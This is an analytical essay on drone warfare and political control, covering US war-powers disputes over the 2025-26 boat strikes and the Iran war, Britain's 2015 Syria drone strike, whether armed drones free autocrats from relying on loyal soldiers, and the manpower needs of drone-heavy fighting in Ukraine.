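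### Drug boats, 2025 and 2026

On 2 September 2025 the United States destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed the people aboard, whom the government called "narcoterrorists". President Trump reported the strike to Congress on 4 September, and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on 3 November. By 2 November, American forces had carried out 15 strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific and killed 65 people.

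That week Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the limit did not apply. In *Trump administration says War Powers Resolution does not apply to boat strikes*, Fouda (2025) reported an unnamed senior official's explanation that the strikes were "conducted largely by unmanned aerial vehicles" launched from ships in international waters, "too far away for the crews of the targeted vessels to endanger American personnel". The official told the *Washington Post* that even on its broadest reading the law concerned placing American service members "in harm's way".

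The official's argument went further than Koh's. The United States was not supporting an allied operation or a UN resolution, and the official did not rely on the campaign being small, so the argument rested only on the safety of the Americans. On this reading, a president could sink boats for ten years and kill thousands of people without starting the 60-day clock, as long as nobody on the boats could shoot back.

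The government also needed the strikes to count as war so that the killings would be lawful. Soldiers may kill enemy fighters on sight in an armed conflict, but killing suspected smugglers who threaten nobody is otherwise ordinary homicide. So the administration told Congress that the United States was in a formal armed conflict with the cartels but was not engaged in hostilities with them. Finucane thinks this position would have made no sense to the Congress that passed the law, since the drafters had chosen "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict."

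He also points out that presidents of both parties had reported attacks of this kind as hostilities. Clinton reported the cruise missiles he fired at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama reported his strikes on radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump reported his bombardments of the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. In each case the Americans attacked from a distance at little risk. Trump's own report of the first boat strike is the most awkward example, because the Resolution requires a report only when there are hostilities or when the president has sent combat-equipped troops into another country, and no troops had gone ashore.

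A defender of the administration has two decent answers. First, each of those earlier attacks was over within about a day, so the president lost nothing by reporting it. The meaning of "hostilities" matters only when an operation reaches day 60, and presidents who got that far have usually found a reason to continue. Second, presidents word their reports cautiously and seldom admit that hostilities are the reason for them. Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, an essay about the Iran war from a newsletter on presidential power, collects examples going back to 1975 and concludes that presidents have long exploited the law's loose wording. In August 1983, for instance, the Reagan administration appeared to deny that US Marines in Lebanon were in hostilities, even though hostile fire was killing and wounding them.

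Finucane has the better argument about what Congress meant in 1973. But precedent matters a great deal in a dispute that no court is likely to decide, and the administration can cite a recent one, Libya, set by the other party.

The strikes continued. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counts the attack of 30 November 2026 as the 73rd the government has disclosed. A strike on 5 December killed two more people, bringing the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). Roughly three quarters of these deaths came after the date on which the Resolution, as Finucane reads it, required the campaign to stop.

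Congress has not stopped the strikes. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in October 2025 against a joint resolution to end them, and the House narrowly rejected a similar measure that December. Finucane had warned that the new reading could also weaken Congress's tools, because joint resolutions can be fast-tracked only when there are hostilities to end. In January 2026 Senate Republicans blocked a resolution on Venezuela by arguing that no hostilities were under way there, and Vice President Vance broke the tie.

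In January 2026 the families of Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, 41, sued for compensation in a federal court in Massachusetts. The two men were among six people killed in a US strike on a boat on 14 October 2025. Their relatives say they had been fishing and doing farm work in Venezuela and were on their way home to Trinidad. According to CBS News' *Families of 2 men killed in Caribbean boat strike sue U.S. government*, the complaint cites a statement by Trinidad's government that it had no information linking the two men to illegal activities. NOTUS described the suit as the first to put the legality of the campaign before a federal judge. The suit rests on laws about deaths at sea and wrongs against foreigners, so a judge could rule for the families without deciding what "hostilities" means.

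### Iran, 2026

The war with Iran put American crews in danger. It began on 28 February 2026, and by early May it had killed 13 American service members, injured hundreds more, and killed thousands of people in Iran. Trump reported it to Congress on 2 March, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit fell on 1 May. The administration did not argue that Iran was unable to reach Americans, since the casualties would have disproved it.

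Instead it argued that the hostilities were over. The two sides had agreed a ceasefire on 7 April, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". Senator Kelly's office disputes this testimony in its *Letter to OLC* (2026). On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated". Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) lists what was happening around that time. On the day he sent the letter, Trump told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war." The US Navy was blockading Iran's ports, which American government lawyers regard as an act of war. On 19 April a destroyer had disabled an Iranian ship with gunfire, and Marines had seized it. Three days after the letter, American forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats.

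| | Libya | Drug boats | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress | 21 March 2011 | 4 September 2025 | 2 March 2026 |
| End of the 60 days | 20 May 2011 | 3 November 2025 | 1 May 2026 |
| Americans killed in the operation by then | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Main reason given for not stopping | Limited role and little danger | Boat crews could not reach Americans | A ceasefire had ended the hostilities |
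| What Congress did | Neither authorised the operation nor cut its funding | Voted down attempts to end the strikes | Both chambers told the president to stop |

Congress resisted much harder this time. On 3 June the House passed a concurrent resolution directing Trump to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran, and on 23 June the Senate passed it by 50 votes to 48. Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* that this was the first time in the 53 years of the War Powers Resolution that both chambers had passed such a concurrent resolution. Under *Chadha* it was probably not binding, though Anderson (2026) argues in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that such resolutions still have legal effects. One of these comes from a 1952 opinion that judges still follow, in which the Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson wrote that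 a president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress.

By mid-July Trump had declared the ceasefire over, restored the blockade and resumed bombing. The administration seemed to treat this as a new set of hostilities with its own 60-day clock, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026). Finucane calls this "salami-slicing", and earlier presidents did it too. The Reagan administration treated ten months of clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as a series of closed incidents. Obama sent Congress a series of separate reports on his first strikes against Islamic State in 2014, and Biden did the same with strikes on Iranian-backed militias in 2023 and 2024. Even if the July fighting did start a new clock, it would have run out in September, and the war was still going on in late November.

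Further attempts in Congress failed in July and September. On 24 September, the advocacy group NIAC Action asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*). Precedent is against the suit, since judges dismissed the cases that members of Congress brought over Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011. In both, they ruled that the members had no standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of personal injury a court can remedy.

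So the limit failed to end a war in which 13 Americans died, just as it had failed to end two campaigns in which none did. To avoid the limit in Iran, the government had to claim that the shooting had stopped, and for a few weeks much of it had, but in the Caribbean it did not have to change anything. American deaths may also help explain why Congress voted as it did, but the war had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and raised costs for consumers around the world, and either could have influenced a senator facing re-election.

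### The drone or the low risk?

Much of this history would be the same without drones. The State Department's definition dates from 1975. In 1999, before armed drones existed, NATO fought a 78-day air war over Kosovo in which no American died in combat. The House split 213 to 213 on whether to authorise it, and Clinton's lawyers later argued that Congress had consented by funding it. In the boat campaign, the official said that drones "largely" made the strikes, so the legal argument must also have covered strikes by crewed aircraft. A pilot a few miles from a speedboat in open sea is hardly in more danger than a drone operator. The government's argument is about risk, so it applies to any weapon that outranges the enemy.

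Conversely, the 1983 deployment to Lebanon suggests that risk to troops can lead Congress to assert its authority. After Marines died there, Congress passed a law, which Reagan signed, declaring that the War Powers Resolution's time limit had begun to run and authorizing the deployment for 18 months. Congress has seldom won a dispute over war powers so clearly.

Drones let presidents sustain attacks for longer without putting their own forces at risk. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit affects only operations that last longer than that, and most attacks that were safe for the attacker used to be much shorter. Drones can keep hitting boats for a year without the risk increasing. Before drones, a president who wanted a long campaign usually had to accept some danger to his own forces, as Nixon did over Cambodia. The Kosovo campaign was about the longest air war that was safe for the attacker.

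Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, and the law professor Matthew Waxman made a broader version of this argument in 2016 in *The Legal Legacy of Light-Footprint Warfare*, which covers drones, special forces, cyberattacks and other methods that need few Americans on the ground. Obama came to office promising to restrain presidential war-making, but they argue that he left the presidency with more power to use force than he had inherited. They think light-footprint warfare made this easier because it draws far less attention from Congress and the public than a large ground war. Special forces do take casualties, so on this account an operation's small size matters as well as its safety.

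Waxman also thinks the Resolution helps Congress even when presidents stretch it, because the clock and the fast votes set a date on which members must take a position and make it less risky for them to oppose a war already under way. If so, the government's reading of "hostilities" does the most damage where Congress is paying the least attention. Members would have debated the Iran war anyway, but without a deadline, nothing obliges them to consider the boat strikes.

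### Strikes that Congress could not discuss

The War Powers Resolution covers only the armed forces. In 1973 Senator Thomas Eagleton proposed extending it to people working for the CIA, but the Senate voted his amendment down. A CIA drone strike therefore requires no 48-hour report and does not trigger the Resolution's 60-day limit, even if an Air Force drone would have hit the same house. The president must inform the House and Senate intelligence committees, but their members cannot publicly discuss what they hear.

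For years the government would not officially confirm the strikes in Pakistan, although newspapers reported them almost weekly. Obama first spoke of them openly in January 2012, more than seven years after the campaign began. In July 2016 his administration published totals for 2009 to 2015, reporting that 473 strikes outside the main war zones had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Outside monitors put the number of civilians killed several times higher. The administration published no list of individual strikes, so nobody could find out which ones the two sides had counted differently. Obama also ordered the government to publish such figures every year, but Trump cancelled that requirement in 2019.

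Defenders of the programme say that the right people in Congress knew about the strikes. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in 2012 that its staff met every month to review the strikes and watched video of some of them. This oversight is a check on carelessness and on strikes the committee thinks unlawful, but it does little for voters or the hundreds of members who are not on the intelligence committees. A committee member who objected could not tell constituents why.

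Secret wars are much older than drones. The CIA ran one in Laos in the 1960s, with its own airline and a large local army. Drones make secrecy easier because no pilot can be captured, but the agency could have kept the legal reasoning for its strikes and the death toll secret with any aircraft.

The military runs the boat campaign and announces the strikes on social media, but the government keeps secret who died and why it thinks it may legally kill them. Southern Command gave no names or nationalities for the six people it killed on 30 November. The main legal opinion is still secret, although Just Security noted that the administration released its opinion on the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro almost at once. Trump has publicly defended the strikes by claiming that every boat destroyed saves 25,000 American lives, but officials who know the opinion told The Intercept (2025) that it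 relies on the money the drugs would earn. Under that theory, the cargo is the lawful military target and the people on board count as collateral damage.

Civil liberties groups have sued to obtain the opinion, and a court heard the case in June 2026. The ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* says that, according to press reports, the opinion also claims to protect the people who ordered or carried out the strikes from later prosecution. This also bears on consent, because a drone crew can refuse an order it thinks criminal, and a secret promise of immunity makes refusing less likely.

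### Britain's strike in Syria

British prime ministers can order the use of force without a vote, under powers that once belonged to the monarch. But since the Iraq war in 2003, governments have usually asked the House of Commons first, and by the 2010s many people regarded this as a rule. In August 2013 the Commons voted 285 to 272 against supporting military action against the Syrian government. David Cameron accepted the result, though no law required him to. In September 2014 the Commons approved air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq, but not in Syria.

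On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff, near the Syrian city of Raqqa. Another British man, Ruhul Amin, died with him. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament on 7 September. He argued that Khan had been planning attacks in Britain, that there was no other way to stop him, and that he had always reserved the right to act in an emergency and explain to Parliament afterwards. The government did not publish its legal advice. Two parliamentary committees investigated, and the one that oversees the intelligence services complained in 2017 that ministers had withheld documents it considered relevant.

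The drone seems to have mattered here. British Reapers had been gathering intelligence over Syria since the previous autumn, which had not needed a vote, so a Reaper was available when the government wanted to strike. Sending a jet and its crew into Syria would have been a more visible break with the Commons' decision.

But other British cases suggest that drones were not the reason governments acted without a vote. In July 2015 ministers admitted that a few British pilots on exchange with allied forces had already flown missions over Syria. The Commons did not approve air strikes there until that December, by 397 to 223. In April 2018 Theresa May sent four crewed Tornado jets to fire missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites without asking Parliament. In January 2024 Rishi Sunak also sent crewed jets to strike targets in Yemen without asking Parliament. British governments felt able to skip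 the vote when the attack was brief and the danger small, whether or not the aircraft had a crew.

### Defining hostilities by the force used

Reformers in the United States want to change the definition of hostilities. The Senate version is the National Security Powers Act, which the Democrat Chris Murphy, the Republican Mike Lee and the independent Bernie Sanders introduced in 2021. Under the act, hostilities would include any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, even if it was remote or intermittent. That definition would have covered Libya and every strike in the Caribbean, whether or not anyone on a boat could shoot back.

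Jim McGovern, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced a companion bill in the House. Both bills would cut the time limit from 60 days to 20 by default and automatically cut off money for any operation that went past it. Just Security considers the automatic cut-off the more important change. At present Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to stop a war that a president insists on fighting. With the cut-off, the president would need a majority to continue. Officials who spent money anyway would be breaking a separate law against unauthorised spending. The House bill would also make it easier to bring war powers disputes before a judge.

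Both bills let a president repel an attack without asking Congress first. Opponents usually object that a president must be able to act quickly, and that a definition this broad would start the 20-day clock for a hostage rescue, but past operations suggest that 20 days is enough. Researchers at New York University reviewed the unclassified reports that presidents have sent under the Resolution. Nearly 40 described hostilities that the president justified as a response to a threat, a rescue or the protection of Americans, and 30 of those operations ended within two days.

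A harder problem is that presidents would shift to whatever the new law left open. They could describe more attacks as self-defence, as the bills' supporters expect. They could also hand more strikes to the CIA, unless Congress covered the agency in the new law. It rejected Senator Eagleton's proposal to do that in 1973.

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, and many of them want to end the war with Iran. But Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, calculates that they will still lack the 60 Senate votes needed to get past a filibuster, and will be far short of the votes to override a veto. He expects them to try to attach limits on the war to bills that the president needs and would find hard to veto. Congress ended the bombing of Cambodia this way in 1973, by attaching limits to money that Nixon wanted.

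Refusing funds works best against expensive wars. The administration had to ask for extra money to fight Iran, and opponents in the Senate could refuse it. A president who can pay for a drone campaign out of the ordinary defence budget does not have to ask for more.

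## Do drones free autocrats from relying on loyal soldiers?

An autocrat is barely constrained by the limits that American presidents have worked around, because he can appoint the judges and pack the legislature. But he still depends on his soldiers and police. If they refuse to fire on a crowd that wants him gone, he may have to flee within days, and the officers who do obey him may one day remove him themselves. Armed drones could reduce this dependence because a small number of trusted people can use them to kill.

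### When soldiers refuse

According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), the political scientist Milan Svolik identified revolution from below and palace coups from within as the two main threats to authoritarian regimes in the decades after the Second World War. Coups are common compared with the other ways autocrats lose power. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) treats this as unsurprising, since an autocrat needs an inner circle to stay in power and its members are best placed to take it from him. The army he needs to stop a revolution is also strong enough to stage a coup.

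In an interview with the Belfer Center, Erica Chenoweth, who studies civil resistance, said that rulers rely entirely on the cooperation and obedience of people in various "pillars of support", an idea from Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action. The security forces are the most important pillar during mass protests.

In July 2024 students in Bangladesh led protests against Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for 15 years and had won her last election without the main opposition party taking part. Police and paramilitaries obeyed her government and shot protesters, some at point-blank range, but the protests grew. On 20 July the government declared a curfew and sent in the army. Some soldiers also fired on protesters, but the UN human rights office reports that junior officers increasingly resisted orders to shoot and raised their objections with the army chief at a large meeting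 on 3 August. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) reports, citing officers who knew of the discussions, that he and his generals decided the following night that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Hasina fled the next day.

In Madagascar, the soldiers who refused to shoot also took over the government. Protests began there on 25 September 2025. The UN counted at least 22 deaths in the first weeks, a figure President Andry Rajoelina disputed. On 11 October soldiers from an elite unit called CAPSAT left their barracks, clashed with gendarmes and escorted protesters to the main square. Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT told other troops not to accept orders "to shoot at your friends", according to Africanews' *Soldiers join protestors as president denounces 'coup attempt'* (2025). Two days later the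 president had reportedly left the country, according to DW's *Why is the CAPSAT army unit so influential?* (2025). CAPSAT had helped Rajoelina take power 16 years earlier. Randrianirina became president within a week of the mutiny.

Soldiers' refusal to shoot protesters does not always put citizens in charge. Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017) makes this point about Egypt, where the army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013 after huge protests. Some senior officers had been asking opposition groups as early as February whether they would approve of his removal, which makes the army's change of sides look more like a popular coup than a response to the crowds.

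Soldiers often obey orders to use force against civilians. On 12 November 1991 Indonesian troops opened fire on a peaceful funeral procession in Dili, the capital of East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country, had invaded the overwhelmingly Catholic territory in 1975. The political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that protesters may have less influence over soldiers when the "social distance" between them, in culture, religion and language, is large. Rulers can also look for more willing commanders. In Beijing in 1989 a general refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, and the government found other commanders who would.

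The soldiers' obedience did not end East Timor's independence movement. A British film-maker recorded the massacre, and the footage caused outrage abroad. The movement then decided to win over ordinary Indonesians, who also lived under Suharto's dictatorship and the same army. Suharto fell in 1998, and East Timor voted for independence the next year.

### How much defection matters

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of defection. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or win independence, and records whether each was mainly violent or nonviolent and how it ended. It counts a defection only when the security forces' obedience broke down on a large scale.

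| | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Successful campaigns in which security forces defected | 52% | 32% |
| Effect of defection on the odds of success | 46.5 times higher | 2.1 times higher, not statistically significant |

The article describes nonviolent campaigns with defections as 46 times more likely to succeed, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. A campaign with a 25 percent chance of success without defections would have about a 94 percent chance with them, which is a very large increase but less than fourfold.

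Part of the link between defection and a campaign's success probably runs the other way, because soldiers abandon rulers who are about to fall anyway. The data record whether forces defected at any point during a campaign, so they do not show which came first, and Stephan and Chenoweth say their design does not establish causes. The data also miss movements that a government crushed before they became widely known, which are the cases where soldiers' obedience served the ruler best. The estimate for nonviolent campaigns rests on 94 cases.

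Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without the security forces defecting. In several of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials withdrew their support instead. So even an autocrat with perfectly loyal troops could fall, because he also needs people to run the ministries, railways and power stations.

### Why a distrustful ruler might want drones

Rulers who distrust their soldiers have long created separate forces to watch the army. President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan built up the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of militias in Darfur, partly to protect himself from his generals. In April 2019, during mass protests, the group's commander joined the generals who overthrew Bashir.

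Drones could let an autocrat rely on a much smaller force that is easier to supervise. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) argue in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* that the unwillingness of large numbers of troops to fire on fellow citizens has often thwarted repression, and that drones greatly reduce the number who must be persuaded. Crews can work from a central place where the people most loyal to the ruler watch them directly. The three suspected that the drones of the time might have their greatest effects in domestic control, which had received much less attention than American strikes abroad. They quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who predicted that regimes that distrust their own people would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI, also raises this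 prospect.

In an interview for CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, Matthew Fuhrmann said that drones centralise the use of force and so attract leaders who distrust the military. Central control also makes it harder to disobey quietly. A soldier at a roadblock can aim over people's heads or arrive late without his commander ever knowing, but a drone operator's commander can watch the same video as the operator.

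Suppose a ruler has 3,000 soldiers in the capital and needs 2,000 of them to clear the streets, but 60 percent would refuse to shoot. Only 1,200 would obey, so the operation would fail. If 30 people could do the killing with drones, he could easily find them among the 1,200. But the other 1,800 soldiers would still be armed and in the city, having just watched him attack their neighbours, and they could march on the palace.

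Drones therefore help a ruler more against soldiers who refuse orders than against a coup. They may make a coup easier for the few people who control them, because those people become part of the inner circle that a ruler has most reason to fear. In most countries the armed forces own the armed drones. If Hasina had wanted drone strikes on the crowds in Dhaka, she would have needed the generals who had just refused to enforce her curfew.

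Drones cannot arrest anyone, guard a ministry or keep crowds out of a square. Large drones also need airfields and big support crews, although most of those people never have to decide whether to fire.

### Which governments bought them

If distrust of soldiers creates demand for drones, autocracies should be more eager than democracies to acquire them. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found that the type of government made no significant difference to whether states sought or obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2010. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. Horowitz and his colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market.

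Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a reprint of a 2020 article by the same researchers, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Nine of the 11 were not democracies when they first acquired armed drones. Between 2011 and 2019, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them.

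The United States sold armed drones to only one country, France, in those years. In 1987 it had agreed to restrict exports of missiles and large drones. Its 2015 export policy barred buyers from using military drones for unlawful force against their own populations, while China attached fewer conditions to its sales.

These findings show that autocrats wanted armed drones once somebody would sell them, but not why. Countries that faced terrorism or wanted international status were also likelier to seek drones. The lack of any difference before 2010 is also a problem for the argument about distrust, since dictators had just as much reason to fear their armies in 1995. A defender could reply that few governments pursue a weapon they have no realistic hope of getting. Distrust may well be one motive among several, but nobody has measured how much rulers fear their armies and checked whether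 the most fearful bought drones first.

A ruler who replaces unreliable soldiers with imported drones also has to stay on good terms with the seller. The United States can cut off spare parts and ammunition to a buyer that breaks its rules, and even France once needed American permission to deploy its Reapers. But the seller may care very little about how the ruler treats his people.

### Ethiopia, Sudan and Myanmar

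Several kinds of government have used armed drones inside their own borders. Turkey has used them against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Nigeria against Boko Haram, and Iraq against Islamic State. Most of the better-documented cases in autocracies are also campaigns against armed groups.

The fighting in Ethiopia this autumn shows how useful drones are to a government and what work they still leave to soldiers. The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which fought the federal government from 2020 to 2022, seized the airport of Mekelle, Tigray's capital, on 23 September 2026. By the end of October the government had pushed the rebels out of their strongholds. Its large supply of drones gave it a decisive advantage, according to AFP's *Drone strikes in Ethiopia kill at least 25* (2026). The same article reports strikes that killed civilians in two regions. In Tigray, a strike hit people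 gathering grain from a lorry that another strike had destroyed the night before.

On 29 October, a drone attacked a camp for displaced people in the Amhara region. Residents said it killed 16, including three pregnant women and an eight-year-old girl. A witness quoted in allAfrica's *Drone Strike Kills 16, Injures 22 At Hayiq Jari 2 IDP Camp* (2026) counted at least five strikes, about 15 minutes apart, while people were inside their shelters. Earlier that month, drones had reportedly killed nine displaced people at a camp in Tigray, according to allAfrica's *Drone Strikes Kill Civilians Including IDPs in Tigray's Shiraro and Adwa* (2026). The army did not answer AFP's questions, so it isn't clear what the crews thought they were attacking. In Amhara, the gaps between strikes gave the crews several chances to stop if they could see a camp.

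There is little sign that the government used drones because soldiers would have refused. Federal and Eritrean soldiers killed many civilians at close range in the war of 2020 to 2022, and troops still had to retake the airport and occupy Mekelle. AP's *Ethiopian commander reports drone strikes in Tigray as markets reopen* (2026) describes federal soldiers and the allied Tigray Peace Force in control of the city, with the allied fighters guarding against looting. That force includes former members of the TPLF's armed wing, so the government benefited from men who had changed sides. The government had better air power from the start, but Africa Confidential's *Abiy's military advantage meets a broader insurgent challenge* (2026) reported in September that its opponents were stretching its forces across several fronts.

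Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) argue in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that cheap drones had already added thousands of civilian casualties in Ethiopia and made the government less willing to negotiate peace. A government that can keep attacking a region at little risk has less need to reach an agreement with the people who live there, and so less need for their consent.

In Sudan, drones helped the ruler's opponents at least as much as the ruler. When the civil war began in 2023, only the army had an air force. It was fighting the Rapid Support Forces, which Bashir had built up. The United Arab Emirates supplied the Rapid Support Forces with Chinese-made drones, while Iran and Egypt sent drones to the army. Schwartz and colleagues think this evened the contest and prolonged the war.

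Myanmar's army shot large numbers of protesters after its 2021 coup, so it did not need drones to make up for soldiers refusing to fire. Many of its opponents then took up arms. China gave the junta drones, but the junta still began conscripting young people in 2024, which suggests that drones could not replace its soldiers.

Unarmed drones may be more useful than armed ones to an autocrat who faces no rebellion. China sent surveillance drones to monitor protests in Xinjiang in 2014, according to Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*, and has used them to watch Uyghurs there. Cameras help the police find the person they want before a crowd forms and someone has to shoot at it. But officers still have to make the arrest, and China's mass internment of Uyghurs required a great many of them.

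### Cheap drones for rebels and plotters

A commercial drone costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, while a military helicopter costs millions. The number of non-state armed groups launching drone attacks rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to conflict data that Schwartz and colleagues cite. Over the same period, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40. In Myanmar, an engineer for one rebel group builds drones in a cave with a 3-D printer, parts from Chinese commercial models and advice from online chat rooms. The Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began making its own drones in 2019 and led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Assad had an air force, but his army largely stopped fighting within two weeks.

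Some rebels get much better drones from abroad. Rwandan drone strikes supported the M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as they captured the region's largest cities. Ethiopia says that Sudan smuggled an Iranian-designed attack drone to the Tigrayan rebels, though part of the evidence is a memo of uncertain origin (McKay 2026, *Drones, Paperwork and Proxy War*). Chávez and Swed studied 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019 and found that links to other groups were the strongest predictor of drone adoption. That should worry rulers, because the rest of a network keeps its knowledge when one bomb-maker is arrested.

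Drones help both rulers and plotters by letting them act with fewer people. Police states are good at catching large conspiracies, because any member might inform, but a drone attack needs only a few people. In August 2018 drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while Nicolás Maduro was speaking. In February 2025 Hun Sen, who holds most of the power in Cambodia, said that the authorities had uncovered a plot to kill him with drones at his mansion. In *Despots face a security rethink in the age of drones* (2025), Radio Free Asia could not tell whether this was true, and mentioned suspicions that he wanted to justify a law branding his opponents as terrorists.

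### Do drones keep rulers in power?

Very little research directly addresses whether drones free autocrats from relying on loyal soldiers. *Unusual middle power activism and regime survival* (2023) is one of the few studies that link drones to a government's survival. It argues that Turkey's drone programme strengthened its government at home through national pride, better border security and a more assertive foreign policy. None of these involves replacing soldiers who might refuse orders, and national pride and better border security would probably please voters in a democracy too.

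The 18-country study by Schwartz and colleagues found that terrorism fell after governments obtained armed drones. This could help a ruler stay in office, but terrorists seldom overthrow governments, and the study did not measure coups or mass protests. A researcher quoted by ScienceBlog claims more broadly that cheap, effective modern weapons give autocrats powerful means of repression without the old bargain of taxes for votes. If he is right, drones add slightly to the advantage autocrats already had from rifles, armoured vehicles and helicopters.

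A proper test would compare how often soldiers refused orders, and how much their refusal mattered, in autocracies that faced similar protests with and without armed drones. There are too few cases to do this, because autocrats have mostly used armed drones against rebels in the countryside and seldom against crowds in a capital. There is no well-documented case of a ruler staying in power by using drones after the army refused to shoot.

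## Do wars fought largely with drones still need many people?

An autocrat who replaced unreliable soldiers with drones would still need people to run the drones, and large drones need many. In 2011, US Air Force officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that keeping one Reaper in the air around the clock took about 180 people, and a Global Hawk, a larger unarmed spy drone, took about 300. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people for a mission.

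Most of the 180 do support work, but even the flying takes more than one crew. One pilot and one sensor operator are at the controls at any moment, and the patrol runs all 168 hours of the week. If each pilot flies 30 hours a week, the patrol needs five or six pilots, plus more to cover illness, training and leave. The Air Force considered ten pilots per patrol the right number and often had fewer. Many left, and by 2016 it was offering drone pilots up to $35,000 a year to stay.

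The F-16 comparison is a little misleading, because a fighter's mission lasts a few hours and a drone patrol lasts all day. The drone may well need fewer people for each hour over the target. It needs more people in total because governments usually want to watch a place all day if they can.

American drone crews mostly worked in safety because their enemies could not reach a base in Nevada. Russia and Ukraine both have huge numbers of drones and hunt each other's crews, so their war is a harder test of whether drones let a state do without people.

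### Losses in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between the start of 2026 and late October, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The monthly figures range from about 26,000 in February to 34,000 in March, according to h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary. The ministry says it has video of every hit, which makes the figures harder to invent outright, but the same man can be hit twice, and a video doesn't always show whether he survived.

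The General Staff's separate count of Russian losses from all causes had reached 1,581,840 by 27 October, up from about 1.2 million at the start of the year. Drones would therefore account for roughly four fifths of Russian losses in 2026. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a similar estimate of total Russian casualties, nearly 1.2 million by the end of 2025, including up to 325,000 deaths. It put Ukraine's casualties at 500,000 to 600,000.

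These are the losses of a mass war, and drones may increase the share of casualties that the army must replace. Ukrainian commanders say that up to 70 percent of Russian casualties now die, according to the government outlet UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*. The think tank's figures imply that about a quarter died earlier in the war. If a quarter of 1,000 casualties die and half of the wounded return to duty, the army must replace 625 men. If 70 percent die, it must replace 850. The 70 percent figure may apply only to the worst parts of the front, but even a smaller rise would mean that Russia needs more recruits for the same number of casualties.

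Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate drone branch, have 2.5 percent of the army's personnel and make 35 percent of its hits on enemy targets, according to *Сили безпілотних систем* by Радіо Свобода, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service. In an army of around 900,000, that share would be a little over 20,000 people, each making about 20 times as many hits on average as soldiers elsewhere in the army. This is the best evidence that a few people with drones can do the work of many. But the other 97.5 percent includes cooks, medics, drone crews in ordinary brigades, and the infantry who keep Russian troops from reaching the operators.

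### An assault with no soldiers

In December 2024 the 13th Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending in any soldiers. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes an attack by dozens of machines. Ground robots carried machine guns, some flying drones carried grenades or rifles, and others exploded on impact. They overran the positions, cleared nearby mines and set up a defensive perimeter. Soldiers steered all of them from a distance, so the attack still needed people but put them in much less danger.

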